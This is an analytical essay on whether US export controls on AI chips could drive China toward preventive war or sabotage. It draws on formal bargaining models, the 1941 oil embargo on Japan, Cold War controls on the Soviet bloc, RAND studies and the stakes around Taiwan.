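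Powell instead measures the costs of war as the share of the stakes it destroys, and gets a similar result. If very patient states expect war to destroy a tenth of the stakes, a shift of just over 11 percentage points in the chance of winning can make bargaining break down. If they expect it to destroy half, even a shift from certain defeat to certain victory is not enough.

This is the main reason to doubt that two nuclear powers would fight a preventive war over AI. But a declining state has options that would do it less harm than all-out war. Levy, who studies preventive war, points out that even a shift that leaves the stronger state on top can erode its leverage and lead it to carry out a limited strike. The attacker gains less from a limited strike than from a victory, but it also loses less, so a smaller shift may be enough to justify one. The numbers above are therefore a better guide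 to the danger of war than to the danger of sabotage.

### When the leader is the one in decline

The condition can also hold when the declining side is the stronger one. Suppose the leader would win with probability 0.60 today but expects this to fall to 0.35 as its rival catches up. The left side is again 2.25, which exceeds the right side of 0.40 + 1, or 1.4, so no deal holds and the leader does better by attacking.

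Suppose that export controls slow the rival's rise, so the leader's chance falls only to 0.55. The left side drops to 0.45. Fighting is worth 5.5 to the leader and peace can be worth up to 6.45, so the leader no longer has a motive to attack. The rival has no motive either, since it is still getting stronger and loses only time by waiting. The best theoretical case for the controls as an instrument of peace is that a country that can slow its rival by refusing to sell it chips has less reason to bomb the rival's factories.

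Controls that only postpone the leader's fall can still be enough to make a peaceful bargain possible. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a fight drops from 0.60 to 0.35 over five periods, by five percentage points each time. A deal then exists that gives neither side a reason to fight at any stage. For example, the leader could keep between 85 and 100 percent of the benefits in each of those periods and 35 percent afterwards. The rival would accept a small share in the early periods in exchange for rising safely.

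However, Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay. Using the same numbers, suppose the leader's chance falls from 0.60 to 0.35 in two equal steps. Neither step alone breaks the condition. But even if the leader kept everything for two periods, worth 1.9, it could count on no more than about 3.3 from all later periods. The total, about 5.2, is less than the 5.5 that fighting now is worth. A government that checked only next year's change, and not the whole expected path, would miss the problem.

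### The size of the gap and the speed of change

The controls could make a gap close more slowly, keep it the same size or widen it. In the table below, the leader always starts with a 0.60 chance of winning and the rival with 0.40, and the other numbers are as before.

| Effect of the controls | Leader's later chance | Side losing ground | Future loss, F × fall | Loss that rules out a deal | Does a deal exist? |
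|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the rival overtakes | 0.35 | Leader | 2.25 | More than 1.4 | No |
| The gap closes slowly | 0.55 | Leader | 0.45 | More than 1.4 | Yes |
| The gap stays frozen | 0.60 | Neither | 0 | Does not apply | Yes |
| The gap widens a little | 0.65 | Rival | 0.45 | More than 1.6 | Yes |
| The gap widens a lot | 0.85 | Rival | 2.25 | More than 1.6 | No |

The starting gap is the same in every row, so the expected change in power must be what makes a deal impossible in two of them. A state can live for decades beside a much stronger rival without any motive for preventive war, as long as it does not expect to fall further behind. Even two equal states are in danger if one is about to surge ahead.

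Critics and supporters of the controls both tend to skip the question of how fast power would shift. Critics who warn of a desperate China have to show that the controls quickly widen the gap in power, or that Chinese leaders expect them to. In this model, slowing China's rise is not enough. Supporters who say that the controls prevent war have to show that China would otherwise have gained on the United States fast enough to make Washington consider an attack. The evidence in the last section does not settle either point, since the gap has been widening in compute but has stayed roughly steady in AI models.

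The size of the gap does matter in one respect, because a very weak side has little left to lose. In this example, a rival whose chance of winning is already 0.20 or less has no preventive motive, however bad its prospects, because losing that entire chance would hurt it less than a war would. An overwhelming lead might therefore be stable once it existed. The dangerous period would be the years before then, while the rival could still act to prevent it.

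Only a shift in power that is still to come gives China a motive for preventive action. A control that has already done all its damage may cause plenty of resentment, but it gives China no reason to act before things get worse. The 2024 controls on memory are only now taking full effect, and Beijing has to guess what Washington will restrict next, so its expectations matter as much as the facts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that powerful AI may never be able to transform the balance of power, but that the risk of extreme preventive action could still rise if adversaries see American development as a severe enough threat. It recommends that the United States demonstrate that it would not use such AI to threaten the survival of other nations. This addresses the commitment problem directly, but the demonstration has to convince people who know that a later president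 could change course.

Fearon mentions another remedy, which is that a rising state can give away or limit some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. Great powers in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe did something similar when they let rivals make compensating gains. Selling China a limited number of good chips might work the same way if the gap were widening dangerously fast, but it would be a mistake if the gap were closing fast.

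The speed of the shift also makes the possible backlash from the controls look worse. In the invented example in the last section, a rival that built its own chip industry closed the gap by three months a year instead of one. Controls with that effect would calm the leader for a few years, but its lead would then shrink three times as fast.

### Jumps, upkeep and rising states that fight

Much depends on whether an advantage in AI would arrive gradually or all at once. Powell discusses another model by Fearon, in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger, so every concession leads to demands for more. As long as each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the weaker state keeps conceding, because it is never badly enough off to go to war. War comes when a concession causes a jump in strength, as when a mountain pass changes hands. Powell found that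 the jump has to be fairly large. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, only a jump of at least 25 points guarantees fighting.

If AI improves steadily and spreads quickly, as some people expect, the model without jumps fits, and China would adjust to each American advance as it came. If there is a threshold, as others expect, such as AI that rapidly builds better AI, the mountain pass fits better. The same export controls could be fairly harmless in the first case and very dangerous in the second. An agreement that capped China's compute would raise the same issue, because the compute being divided is also a source of future strength.

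Even a constant gap in power carries some risk of war, because the leading country has to spend money to maintain it. Powell cites a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state. Eisenhower seems to have believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or produce some form of dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment. He never started one, but a country that has to spend more and more to keep the same lead could become less willing to keep the peace, even though its position is not getting worse.

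The models also predict that rising states keep the peace, because they gain power by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that some weak but rising states went to war, among them Germany and Japan in the Second World War. They add that earlier explanations took each country's economic growth as given. That is a weakness here, because export controls are an attempt by one country to change another's growth. A rising state can expect the controls to stop its rise, and Japan in 1941, facing an oil embargo, is the obvious case to examine.

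### Sanctions that smooth the shift

McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, formally model how restrictions on trade could prevent a war. They treat sanctions as a tool of military containment. A state that expects a rival to grow dangerously strong can use them to spread out a shift in power that would otherwise lead it to attack. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, sanctions in the model reduce consumption in both countries and shift military power towards the country that imposes them.

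The effect of sanctions on the risk of war depends on their severity. Weak sanctions do not change the balance of power, so the declining state still has a reason to attack. Very severe sanctions can push the target to arm rapidly, or to attack before the sanctions take effect. Moderate sanctions sharply reduce the probability of war.

In the worked example, the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.60 to 0.35 without sanctions. Weak sanctions that hold it at 0.40 still rule out a deal, because the future loss is 1.8 and the limit is 1.4. A deal requires the leader's later chance to stay above about 0.44. But if sanctions raise it past about 0.78, the rival's chance falls below 0.22, which gives the rival a reason to attack. Any value between 0.44 and 0.78 leaves room for a deal. That range is wide in this example, and higher war costs widen it further. Officials in Washington cannot look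 up the real probabilities, however, because they do not know how much their controls slow China's models, let alone how much that changes the outcome of a war.

McCormack and Pascoe discuss two cases in which governments imposed sanctions to destroy an adversary's military capability. One is the US sanctions on Iran during the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s. Iran had dramatically expanded its defense budget and armed forces beforehand, and it depended on Western weapons and parts. After the supply stopped, it had to use poor replacements. Peace Science Digest reports that by the end of the war only 12 of Iran's 500 helicopters still worked, and that it had received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war.

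Those figures show how much damage a cutoff can do to an army that relies on imported equipment. They are weaker evidence that sanctions prevented a war. Iran was fighting Iraq for most of the decade, so combat must account for some of the losses, and it is hard to know whether the United States would have attacked a stronger Iran. China is also better able than Iran was to replace what it cannot buy, since it has a large chip industry, whereas Iran had little capacity to build helicopters.

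The study's advice on how to judge sanctions does apply to chip controls. McCormack and Pascoe point out that a state may impose sanctions to preserve its position when it expects to lose ground. If it still loses some ground, that does not prove the sanctions failed, because it might have lost more without them. By that standard, China's progress since 2022 does not show that the chip controls failed, though a supporter could use the same argument to excuse almost any result.

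### Shifts that a state chooses and others may not see

The argument so far assumes that the shift in power happens on its own and that both sides see it coming. Debs and Monteiro dropped both assumptions in *Known Unknowns* (2014). As Kocher explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, they start from the observation that shifts large and fast enough to threaten peace almost always result from a decision. Japan and West Germany grew quickly in the 1980s, but nobody in Washington saw them as military threats because they had chosen not to build powerful armed forces or nuclear weapons. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, yet a decision to build a bomb would have transformed its position.

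If a state chooses to build up its power, others can try to deter it. Military investments take years to pay off, so a stronger state that sees one begin can threaten to strike before it is complete. A government that expects the strike will not start investing. The dangerous shift therefore never happens where everyone can see the investments, and the commitment problem leads to war only when states are uncertain about what the other side is building. Such uncertainty can cause a war even when the suspected state is building nothing. In Debs and Monteiro's main case, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Bush administration believed that Iraq had a nuclear weapons program when it had none.

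The Iraq case is open to dispute. A comment under Kocher's article cites an objection by the political scientist David Lake, who asked where the uncertainty was when the whole administration, and almost everybody else, was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. A government that is certain and wrong may be as dangerous as one that is unsure. Both problems come from poor information about the other side's program, so the remedy is similar.

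Kocher thought the argument should ease fears of an American preventive war against China. China had become a nuclear power in 1964, which a state can do only once. The main remaining danger was a Chinese navy able to operate worldwide, which would take decades to build in plain view. This reasoning applies poorly to AI. A chip factory is easy to see and takes years to build, but a training run is much harder to observe, and better algorithms can improve a model without any new construction. Estimates of how much American compute Chinese companies rent already differ by more than a factor of ten.

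Deterrence is also harder here. The argument works when the stronger state can credibly threaten to destroy the investment, and a threat to bomb factories in a nuclear-armed country is not very believable. Export controls are a milder response that the United States can carry out. They have not deterred China from investing, and they may have made its progress harder to follow, because smugglers take care not to leave the records that ordinary chip sellers keep. If Debs and Monteiro are right, that loss of information is harmful in itself, because each government will have to plan around what the other might be hiding. Inspections of data centers would reduce the danger even without a limit on compute.

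## Has cutting off a rival's supplies led to war before?

Critics of export controls most often cite the case of Japan, which attacked the United States in December 1941, a little over four months after losing access to American oil. The United States and its allies also withheld advanced technology from the Soviet bloc for over forty years, and the Soviet Union never attacked them. The chip controls resemble the oil embargo in some respects and the Soviet technology controls in others.

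### From scrap iron to a full oil embargo

Japan invaded China in 1937. The United States opposed the war but kept selling Japan much of what it needed to fight, and cut back only gradually. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), President Roosevelt banned sales of high-octane aviation gasoline and some grades of steel and scrap iron in July 1940. He extended the ban to all scrap in September, and by January 1941 he had added iron ore, steel and copper. Japanese steel mills had to run well below capacity.

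None of this led to war. Japan stockpiled instead. Starting in late 1940, it spent 660 million yen on critical materials, according to *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941). It also tried to buy more oil from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, but the talks collapsed in June 1941. In July, Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, within reach of the Dutch oil fields.

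Roosevelt responded on July 26 by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. Japanese buyers then needed one permit to export oil and another to release the dollars to pay for it. Record argues that Roosevelt wanted to keep some oil flowing because he thought a complete cutoff would drive Japan to seize the Indies. The published rules fit that account. In August, the Nelson Evening Mail's *No Oil for Japan* (1941) reported that the rules banned aviation fuels but allowed other petroleum products in usual or pre-war quantities.

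Officials at the State and Treasury departments, who expected Japan to back down under pressure, then refused every application. Roosevelt learned of this after a meeting with Churchill in August and let it stand, for reasons that remain unclear. Britain and the Netherlands had frozen Japanese assets too, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade. The harshest measure was partly unplanned. The same could happen with any control that works through licenses, since the officials who process them can turn a limit into a ban by refusing every application.

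### Oil, ships and time

Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, mostly from the United States. By 1941 it was using more than 32 million barrels a year, according to CIMSEC, a center for the study of maritime security. That is roughly 4.4 million tons, so the 8.4 million tons Japan had in storage would have lasted a little under two years in normal use.

War would use up the oil faster. On October 30, Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's Planning Board, gave ministers a forecast that assumed Japan would capture the southern oil fields. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a study that former Japanese officers prepared for the US Army after the war, records his figures. The last column here is calculated from the others.

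| Year of war | Oil from captured fields (million tons) | Stock at year's end (million tons) | Implied use (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.55 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.15 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 4.75 |

At those rates, Japan would have run out after about 16 months without the captured fields. Even with them, the plan left almost nothing in reserve at the end of the second year. In September, Suzuki had expected liquid fuel to run out sooner, by the following June or July.

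The military balance was also about to turn against Japan. Admiral Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the conference of November 5 that the Japanese navy had three-quarters of the strength of the American navy. But the United States kept 40 percent of its fleet in the Atlantic, so Japan was ahead in the Pacific by 7.5 to 6. Nagano (1941) warned in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* that by the second half of 1942 American preparations would be hard to oppose.

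In late October, the Japanese government studied what would happen if it waited until March 1942 to start the war. *Conclusions Reached After Study of "The Outline for the Execution of the Empire's National Policy"* (1941) records its answers. March looked better diplomatically because the Soviet Union would be weaker and Britain busier, but the delay would make a military offensive "absolutely impossible." Allied air strength in the region had grown by more than 10 percent in two months, and about 4,000 more soldiers were arriving in the Philippines and Malaya each month. The review recommended starting the war by early December.

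Much of this had little to do with the embargo. The United States was arming mainly because of the war in Europe, and would have gained on Japan even if it had kept selling oil.

### What each side wanted

The two governments negotiated until late November. An imperial conference, a meeting of ministers and military chiefs before the emperor, had set Japan's minimum demands on September 6. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, another of the former officers' studies, prints them. The United States and Britain were to stop helping China, add nothing to their forces in the Far East and resume trade with Japan. In return, Japan would not advance from Indochina into any country but China, would leave Indochina once there was a fair peace, and would respect the neutrality of the Philippines.

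Washington wanted Japan out of both China and Indochina. In November Japan offered to withdraw most of its troops from China within two years of a peace settlement but to keep some in the north and on Hainan island for a "suitable period". Japan informally put that period at about 25 years, according to Morton's US Army history, *Japan's Decision for War*. A second offer set most of the China question aside. Under it, Japan would pull back from southern Indochina, and the United States would supply oil and stay out of Japan's dealings with China.

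American planners drafted a temporary deal in reply. The army and navy wanted it because even a few months of peace would let them reinforce the Philippines. China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, protested bitterly, and Churchill supported him. Secretary of State Cordell Hull never presented the draft and instead sent a note on November 26 that called for full withdrawal.

On December 1 the president of Japan's Privy Council, Yoshimichi Hara, asked whether "China" in the American note included Manchuria, which Japan had held for a decade. The foreign minister replied that he was not sure but believed it did. Japan therefore decided on war without knowing exactly what it would have had to give up for peace, and its leaders assumed that this included Manchuria.

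Japan's leaders did not expect an easy victory. Nagano had admitted in September that Japan had no way to invade the United States or break its will. Hara predicted early successes, then a long war that would be extremely hard to sustain. But he also thought that giving in would undo everything Japan had won since 1894, and Prime Minister Tojo feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. They were making the comparison described in the last section, between a bad gamble and a peace they expected to get steadily worse.

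### Did the embargo cause the war or only set its date?

Historians who give the embargo a smaller role point to what Japan was doing before it. Morton dates Japan's program of expansion into Southeast Asia to 1936. By January 1941, Admiral Yamamoto had the idea of attacking Pearl Harbor. On July 2, more than three weeks before the asset freeze, an imperial conference resolved to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and America. *Japan Prepares for Total War*, by the historian Michael Barnhart, goes back further and, according to the student paper *Economic Concerns and Bureaucratic Politics in Japan's Interwar Years*, blames a long search for self-sufficiency combined with rivalry between the army and the navy.

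Record gives the embargo more weight. He calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war, but concludes that Japanese pride and the threat of economic ruin dictated the decision to fight. The former officers go further and write that the cutoff "virtually forced" Japan to study war against three powers at once. They had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, they report that before the summer of 1941 the navy had only an extremely rough study of such a war, and Morton agrees that the two services settled on a common strategy only in mid-August.

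Japan's leaders accepted a risk of war in July, but they didn't choose war until December. The embargo seems to have given them a deadline, because every month of talks used up oil that the navy would need if the talks failed. Even if the embargo affected only the timing, that may have been decisive. On November 13, Japan's ambassador in Washington advised waiting another month or two, until the course of the world war was clearer. The October review had assumed that Germany would defeat the Soviet Union, but within days of Pearl Harbor the German army was retreating from Moscow. With another year of oil, Japanese leaders might have looked at Germany's prospects and decided against war.

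### Two theories of why dependent states fight

The political scientist Dale Copeland drew on this case for his trade expectations theory, set out at length in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Liberals have long argued that trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it, while realists have replied that trade makes states vulnerable and so more likely to fight. Copeland argues that either can be right, depending on whether the dependent state expects the trade to continue.

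Suppose trade is worth 10 to a state, while a cutoff would leave it 20 worse off than if it had never relied on foreign supplies. If the state is 90 percent sure that trade will continue, the relationship is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. If it is only 50 percent sure, the value is −5. Current trade is the same in both cases, but in the second the state expects to lose from a peace that had seemed profitable. In this invented example, it breaks even when it is two-thirds sure that trade will continue.

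On this theory, resuming oil shipments in November 1941 might not have prevented war, because the United States could have stopped them again. Record makes the same point, writing that no Japanese statesman would accept living at Washington's whim.

Monteiro and Debs argue that Copeland's theory is incomplete because he does not explain where expectations come from. They also argue that the weakness that made Japan dependent on American oil made it likely to lose a war, and that the theory does not explain why weakness would make fighting more attractive than peace.

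They argue that a dominant state cannot credibly promise to leave a weaker one's gains alone. Once the weaker state invests, the dominant one can take part of the proceeds or restrict the supplies that made them possible. In the simplest version of their model, the weaker state expects to keep a share of the proceeds equal to its chance of winning a war, so it invests too little and everyone loses the growth that more investment would have brought.

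Suppose output is 20 times the square root of investment, and each unit invested costs 1. A state that kept everything would invest 100, produce 200 and be left with 100. A state with a one-in-four chance of winning a war expects to keep a quarter of its output, so it invests 6.25 and produces 50. After the cost of investment, that leaves the two states 43.75 to share, which is 56.25 less than full investment would leave. A war would settle who is in charge, and the winner could then invest fully. If both states value the next period at 90 percent of this one, war breaks out when its cost to both states combined is below about 27 in each of the model's two periods. If the weaker state had an even chance of winning, the loss from underinvestment would be 25, and war would break out only at combined costs below about 12 per period.

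In this theory, the risk of war is greater when the target of the restrictions is weaker, and also when no institution restrains the dominant state and the target has no large economic sphere of its own. The theory also explains how a rising country such as Japan could start a war, which the standard models rule out. Japan's economy grew from 15 percent of the size of America's in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940.

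But the officials at the imperial conferences talked about oil running out and a naval ratio about to collapse. By those measures Japan was declining, not rising, and the ordinary theory of preventive war explains the decision to fight quite well. The economic theory is more useful for explaining why a country might feel trapped while its economy is growing, which could be China's situation.

*Growth, Import Dependence, and War*, by Bonfatti and O'Rourke, presents a related model in which a blockaded country that depends on imports may attack either the leading power or a resource-rich region, and Japan attacked both.

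### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

The contrary case began in 1949, when the United States and its allies agreed to coordinate their controls on trade with communist countries. They did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which decided by consensus. Its lists covered weapons, nuclear materials and civilian goods with military uses. During the 1950s, members applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union. From the 1960s, computers and chipmaking equipment became increasingly important on the lists. CoCom dissolved in March 1994.

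The Soviet Union responded by copying and stealing. In the late 1960s it chose to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s. In 1981 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, began passing France thousands of documents that revealed a huge Soviet program to acquire Western technology.

The historian Chris Miller reports in *Chip War* (2022) that in 1985 the CIA found Soviet factories reliably producing replicas of Intel and Motorola chips, about five years late. Miller attributes the lag largely to the decision to copy, which kept Soviet engineers working on designs the West had already moved past. Soviet chipmakers also sold mostly to the military, so they lacked the mass consumer market that funded progress elsewhere. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), Benjamin Peters blames infighting among Soviet ministries for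 the failure to build a national computer network.

CoCom was therefore only partly responsible for the Soviet lag in computing. It kept out the best machines and made Soviet factories rely on smuggled equipment and parts. But a planned economy would probably have fallen behind anyway, and nobody can say how many years the embargo added. China has the large consumer market and competing private firms that the Soviet Union lacked, so similar controls could well hold it back less.

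The embargo did not prevent arms control. While CoCom was in force, the two superpowers limited missile defenses and froze launcher numbers in 1972, banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and agreed to cut long-range weapons in 1991. The Soviet Union abandoned a trade agreement with the United States in January 1975 after Congress made normal tariffs depend on freer emigration, but the arms talks continued.

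Export controls on the Soviet Union made one American offer less credible. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Reagan promised to share the missile defenses that the United States hoped to build. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously from a country that would not sell him oil-drilling equipment or even dairy machinery. A government that offers to share the benefits of advanced AI while restricting chips should expect the same answer.

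### Are chips more like oil or like Soviet computers?

| | Japan in 1941 | The Soviet bloc under CoCom | China and AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the shortage bites | Reserves would run out in one to two years | A lag of years, with no deadline | Existing chips keep working, but the gap in compute widens |
| Substitutes | Synthetic fuel, in very small amounts | Copies, stolen technology and Soviet designs | Chinese chips, smuggling, rented compute, better algorithms |
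| A prize to seize | Oil fields in the Dutch East Indies | None that would have solved the problem | Taiwan's chip factories, if they could run after an invasion |
| Nuclear weapons | Neither side | Both sides from 1949 | Both sides |
| Terms for relief | Withdrawal from China and Indochina | No single demand, and some easing as relations improved | None stated in the rules |

Chips differ from oil most clearly in the first two rows. Ships burn their fuel, so Japan's reserves shrank every day that it waited. A chip can run for years, so a country that cannot buy new ones can keep using those it has. A chip cutoff would not stop China's armed forces from moving, since most weapons do not need the newest chips. Japan had tried since 1937 to build a self-sufficient economy, but in July 1941 the Cabinet Planning Board conceded in *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War*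 (1941) that this had so far proved impossible. China's substitutes are poor in quality and limited in number, but they are improving, which gives Beijing a reason to wait that Tokyo did not have.

Japan's war plan depended on supplies from the territories it captured. Suzuki expected some supplies after about six months and full use of the territories after two years. Oil wells are fairly easy to repair, but chip factories need foreign machines, chemicals and engineers, so Taiwan would be much less useful to capture. However, China would also have reasons to act against Taiwan that have nothing to do with chips.

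Nuclear weapons make the Soviet case harder to interpret. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in the year CoCom began, so deterrence could explain why forty years passed without an attack, even if the embargo was highly provocative. But the same deterrent exists between the United States and China, so the Soviet record is a better guide to the danger of open war than the Japanese one.

The terms for lifting the chip controls don't fit either case well. Washington demanded that Japan give up territory, but it has made no such demand of China. It also hasn't said what China could do to get the controls lifted, and it has tightened and loosened them several times. By Copeland's reasoning, this is a poor way to treat a dependent rival, because it gives Chinese leaders reason to expect further cutoffs whatever they do.

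A chip shortage could still come to resemble Japan's oil shortage if Chinese leaders decided that the AI race would soon be over. Suppose they believed that the first country to build AI that could improve itself would gain a permanent advantage, and that this was two years away. Even excellent chips would then be useless to them if they arrived in the third year. The leaders would face a deadline much like the one Suzuki's oil figures implied for Japan, and the Soviet Union's slow, tolerable shortage would no longer be a good comparison.

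## Could the controls push China towards attack or sabotage?

Before attacking or sabotaging American AI development, Chinese leaders would have to believe that advanced AI will give its first owner a large and lasting advantage, and that this owner will be the United States. They would also have to fear what Washington would do with the advantage, and think they could prevent it without suffering unacceptable harm. Critics worry that the export controls strengthen these beliefs. Fewer chips make it harder for China to win the race, and a declared policy of keeping the largest possible lead makes an American victory look more threatening. Each new restriction can also lead Chinese leaders to expect greater losses from waiting.

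An attack could be much smaller than a war. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the US research organization RAND, considers methods ranging from missile strikes to subtle sabotage in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He counts any use of force or related means, such as a cyberattack, as an attack if it is meant to weaken a rival ahead of time.

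### How likely is a preventive attack?

In RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, might lead to preventive war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that judgment.

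The study uses four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in the newsletter *Import AI 430*. One is the kind of shift in power that leaders expect. The danger is greatest if they believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to get AGI to keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. Export controls cannot make AI decisive, but they could prolong an early American lead, because a country needs chips to use AI widely as well as to train it.

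Leaders also have to ask whether an attack would work. To make failure more likely, RAND mainly proposes dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centers, so that progress doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. The controls may also reduce the danger. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and sabotage would set it back by six. China would then be only one month behind. If the controls had stretched the lead to 18 months, the same sabotage would leave China a year behind, with the same risk of retaliation. A wider gap therefore makes any single act of sabotage less useful to China, although it also gives China more reason to want to slow the United States down.

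If China attacked, it would risk retaliation, escalation and lost trade. The controls leave it with slightly less to lose, since it cannot lose access to chips that it already cannot buy. They may also weaken the threat of retaliation in kind, because the smaller they keep China's AI industry, the less China would lose if that industry were damaged in return. Mueller notes that a state losing the AI race might be quite willing to trade "its rook for an opponent's queen", so such a threat might not deter China.

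Finally, a state is more likely to attack if it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. RAND includes in this factor the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, even without a war. Chinese leaders could see the controls as an early sign of such demands. But they have many other reasons to expect trouble with Washington, above all over Taiwan, so it is hard to say how much the controls add to that expectation.

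Burdette and Demelash also find that a country is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The more likely attacker is therefore the country that gets AGI first, which at present would probably be the United States. One plausible reason for the finding is that a country with AGI would know what AGI could do, while a country trying to prevent a monopoly would be relying on a forecast. Chip controls would reduce the leading country's need for force by giving it a peaceful way to delay its rival. But they would also prolong the monopoly, and so give a president more time in which he or she might be tempted to attack.

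### Mutual sabotage and the denial of chips

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a much more dangerous world in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Patell and Guest place this paper and the RAND study at opposite extremes on the likelihood of preventive conflict. Hendrycks and his coauthors define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state racing towards sole possession of it would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, either by covertly degrading its training runs or by physically damaging its infrastructure. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They hope that no state would attempt a monopoly if it expected others to disable the attempt.

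According to Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the strategy has three parts: deterrence; nonproliferation, which includes stopping the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips; and competitiveness, which includes making sure that others do not reach superintelligence first. It isn't obvious that one country can pursue all three against the same rival. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", and denying China chips is a way of putting it at one.

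The parts of the strategy fit together if the restrictions have a limited aim. They also fit if the leading country is content with a modest lead. The strategy directs nonproliferation mainly at rogue actors, such as terrorists who might use AI to develop biological weapons, and China benefits as much as the United States when terrorists cannot get chips. Patell and Guest cite the strategy as an example of deliberately preserving an international balance of AI capabilities.

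The actual controls are broader. They apply to ordinary Chinese companies, and the stated aim of the November 2026 rule is to hold back those companies' training of advanced models. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how superpowers behave, these controls should make Chinese sabotage more likely once they produce a large gap in what the two countries' AI can do. So far, the large gap they have produced is mainly in compute.

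Mazarr, who is also at RAND, doubts that mutual sabotage would work as a deterrent. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or learn enough about the other's progress to know when to strike, since there is no obvious threshold. Each government would grow more suspicious of the other, and a mistake could start a war. These are good reasons not to build a strategy on sabotage, but a frightened government could still attempt something smaller and cause a crisis without stopping the race.

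*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing to superintelligence also imply that China might attack. People who want the United States to race tend to assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On those assumptions, a Chinese government would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might rationally risk a limited attack in the hope that the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman add that having non-nuclear methods available could make an attack more likely, because full-scale retaliation would seem less likely to follow.

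They allow three exceptions. A rival has no reason to attack if it doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, doesn't know about the project, or believes it can win the race itself. The first would contradict the assumption that governments are well informed, and the second is unlikely because a project of the necessary size would be very hard to hide. The third requires a close race, so effective controls would rule it out. A rival a few months behind can try to go faster, but if the controls put it several years behind, it would lose its best alternative to sabotage, even if sabotage could no longer close the gap.

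Not everybody who supports the controls makes this mistake. Katzke and Futerman take no position on whether superintelligence will bring a decisive advantage. They argue only that people who assume it will must accept what follows from that assumption. They also distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more established American goal of a general technological lead, which need not involve such a race. A supporter of the controls can therefore expect a lead that is useful but not decisive. However, a lead too small to frighten China may also be too small to win much from it in a negotiation.

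Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which both states would prefer mutual restraint and each races only because it expects the other to. If they are right, the controls could do harm even without slowing China, because Chinese leaders may take them as evidence that the United States has already chosen to race.

### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most powerful AI chips. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) explains that many people have thought this gave the island a "silicon shield". A Chinese attack could disrupt the supply of chips that China's own companies needed, so Beijing had a reason to hold back.

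Export controls weaken the shield by reducing what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. If Chinese developers cannot buy advanced Taiwanese chips, a war that stopped production would hurt their American competitors far more than it hurt them. Beijing might then see an attack as a way both to achieve unification and to remove the American lead in AI.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also warn that China's window of opportunity may be shrinking. TSMC has committed over $100 billion to new facilities in the United States, and in 2025 its Arizona plant began making the kind of chips that go into Nvidia's processors. But those chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished product. They think the United States is unlikely to achieve meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. A disruption would do the most damage to American AI before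 then.

Part of the shield remains, because Chinese manufacturers still buy many less advanced chips from Taiwan. Chinese AI developers also use Taiwanese-made chips, which they get from smugglers, buy under US licenses or rent in foreign data centers. If the shield theory is right, every leak in the controls gives Beijing a small stake in Taiwan's safety, and the new rule on rented compute will reduce that stake if it works.

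Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that China would gain from an invasion by depriving the United States of chips, and that destroyed factories would serve that purpose as well as captured ones. A common reply is that an invasion would not give China working factories, which is probably true but does not address their concern.

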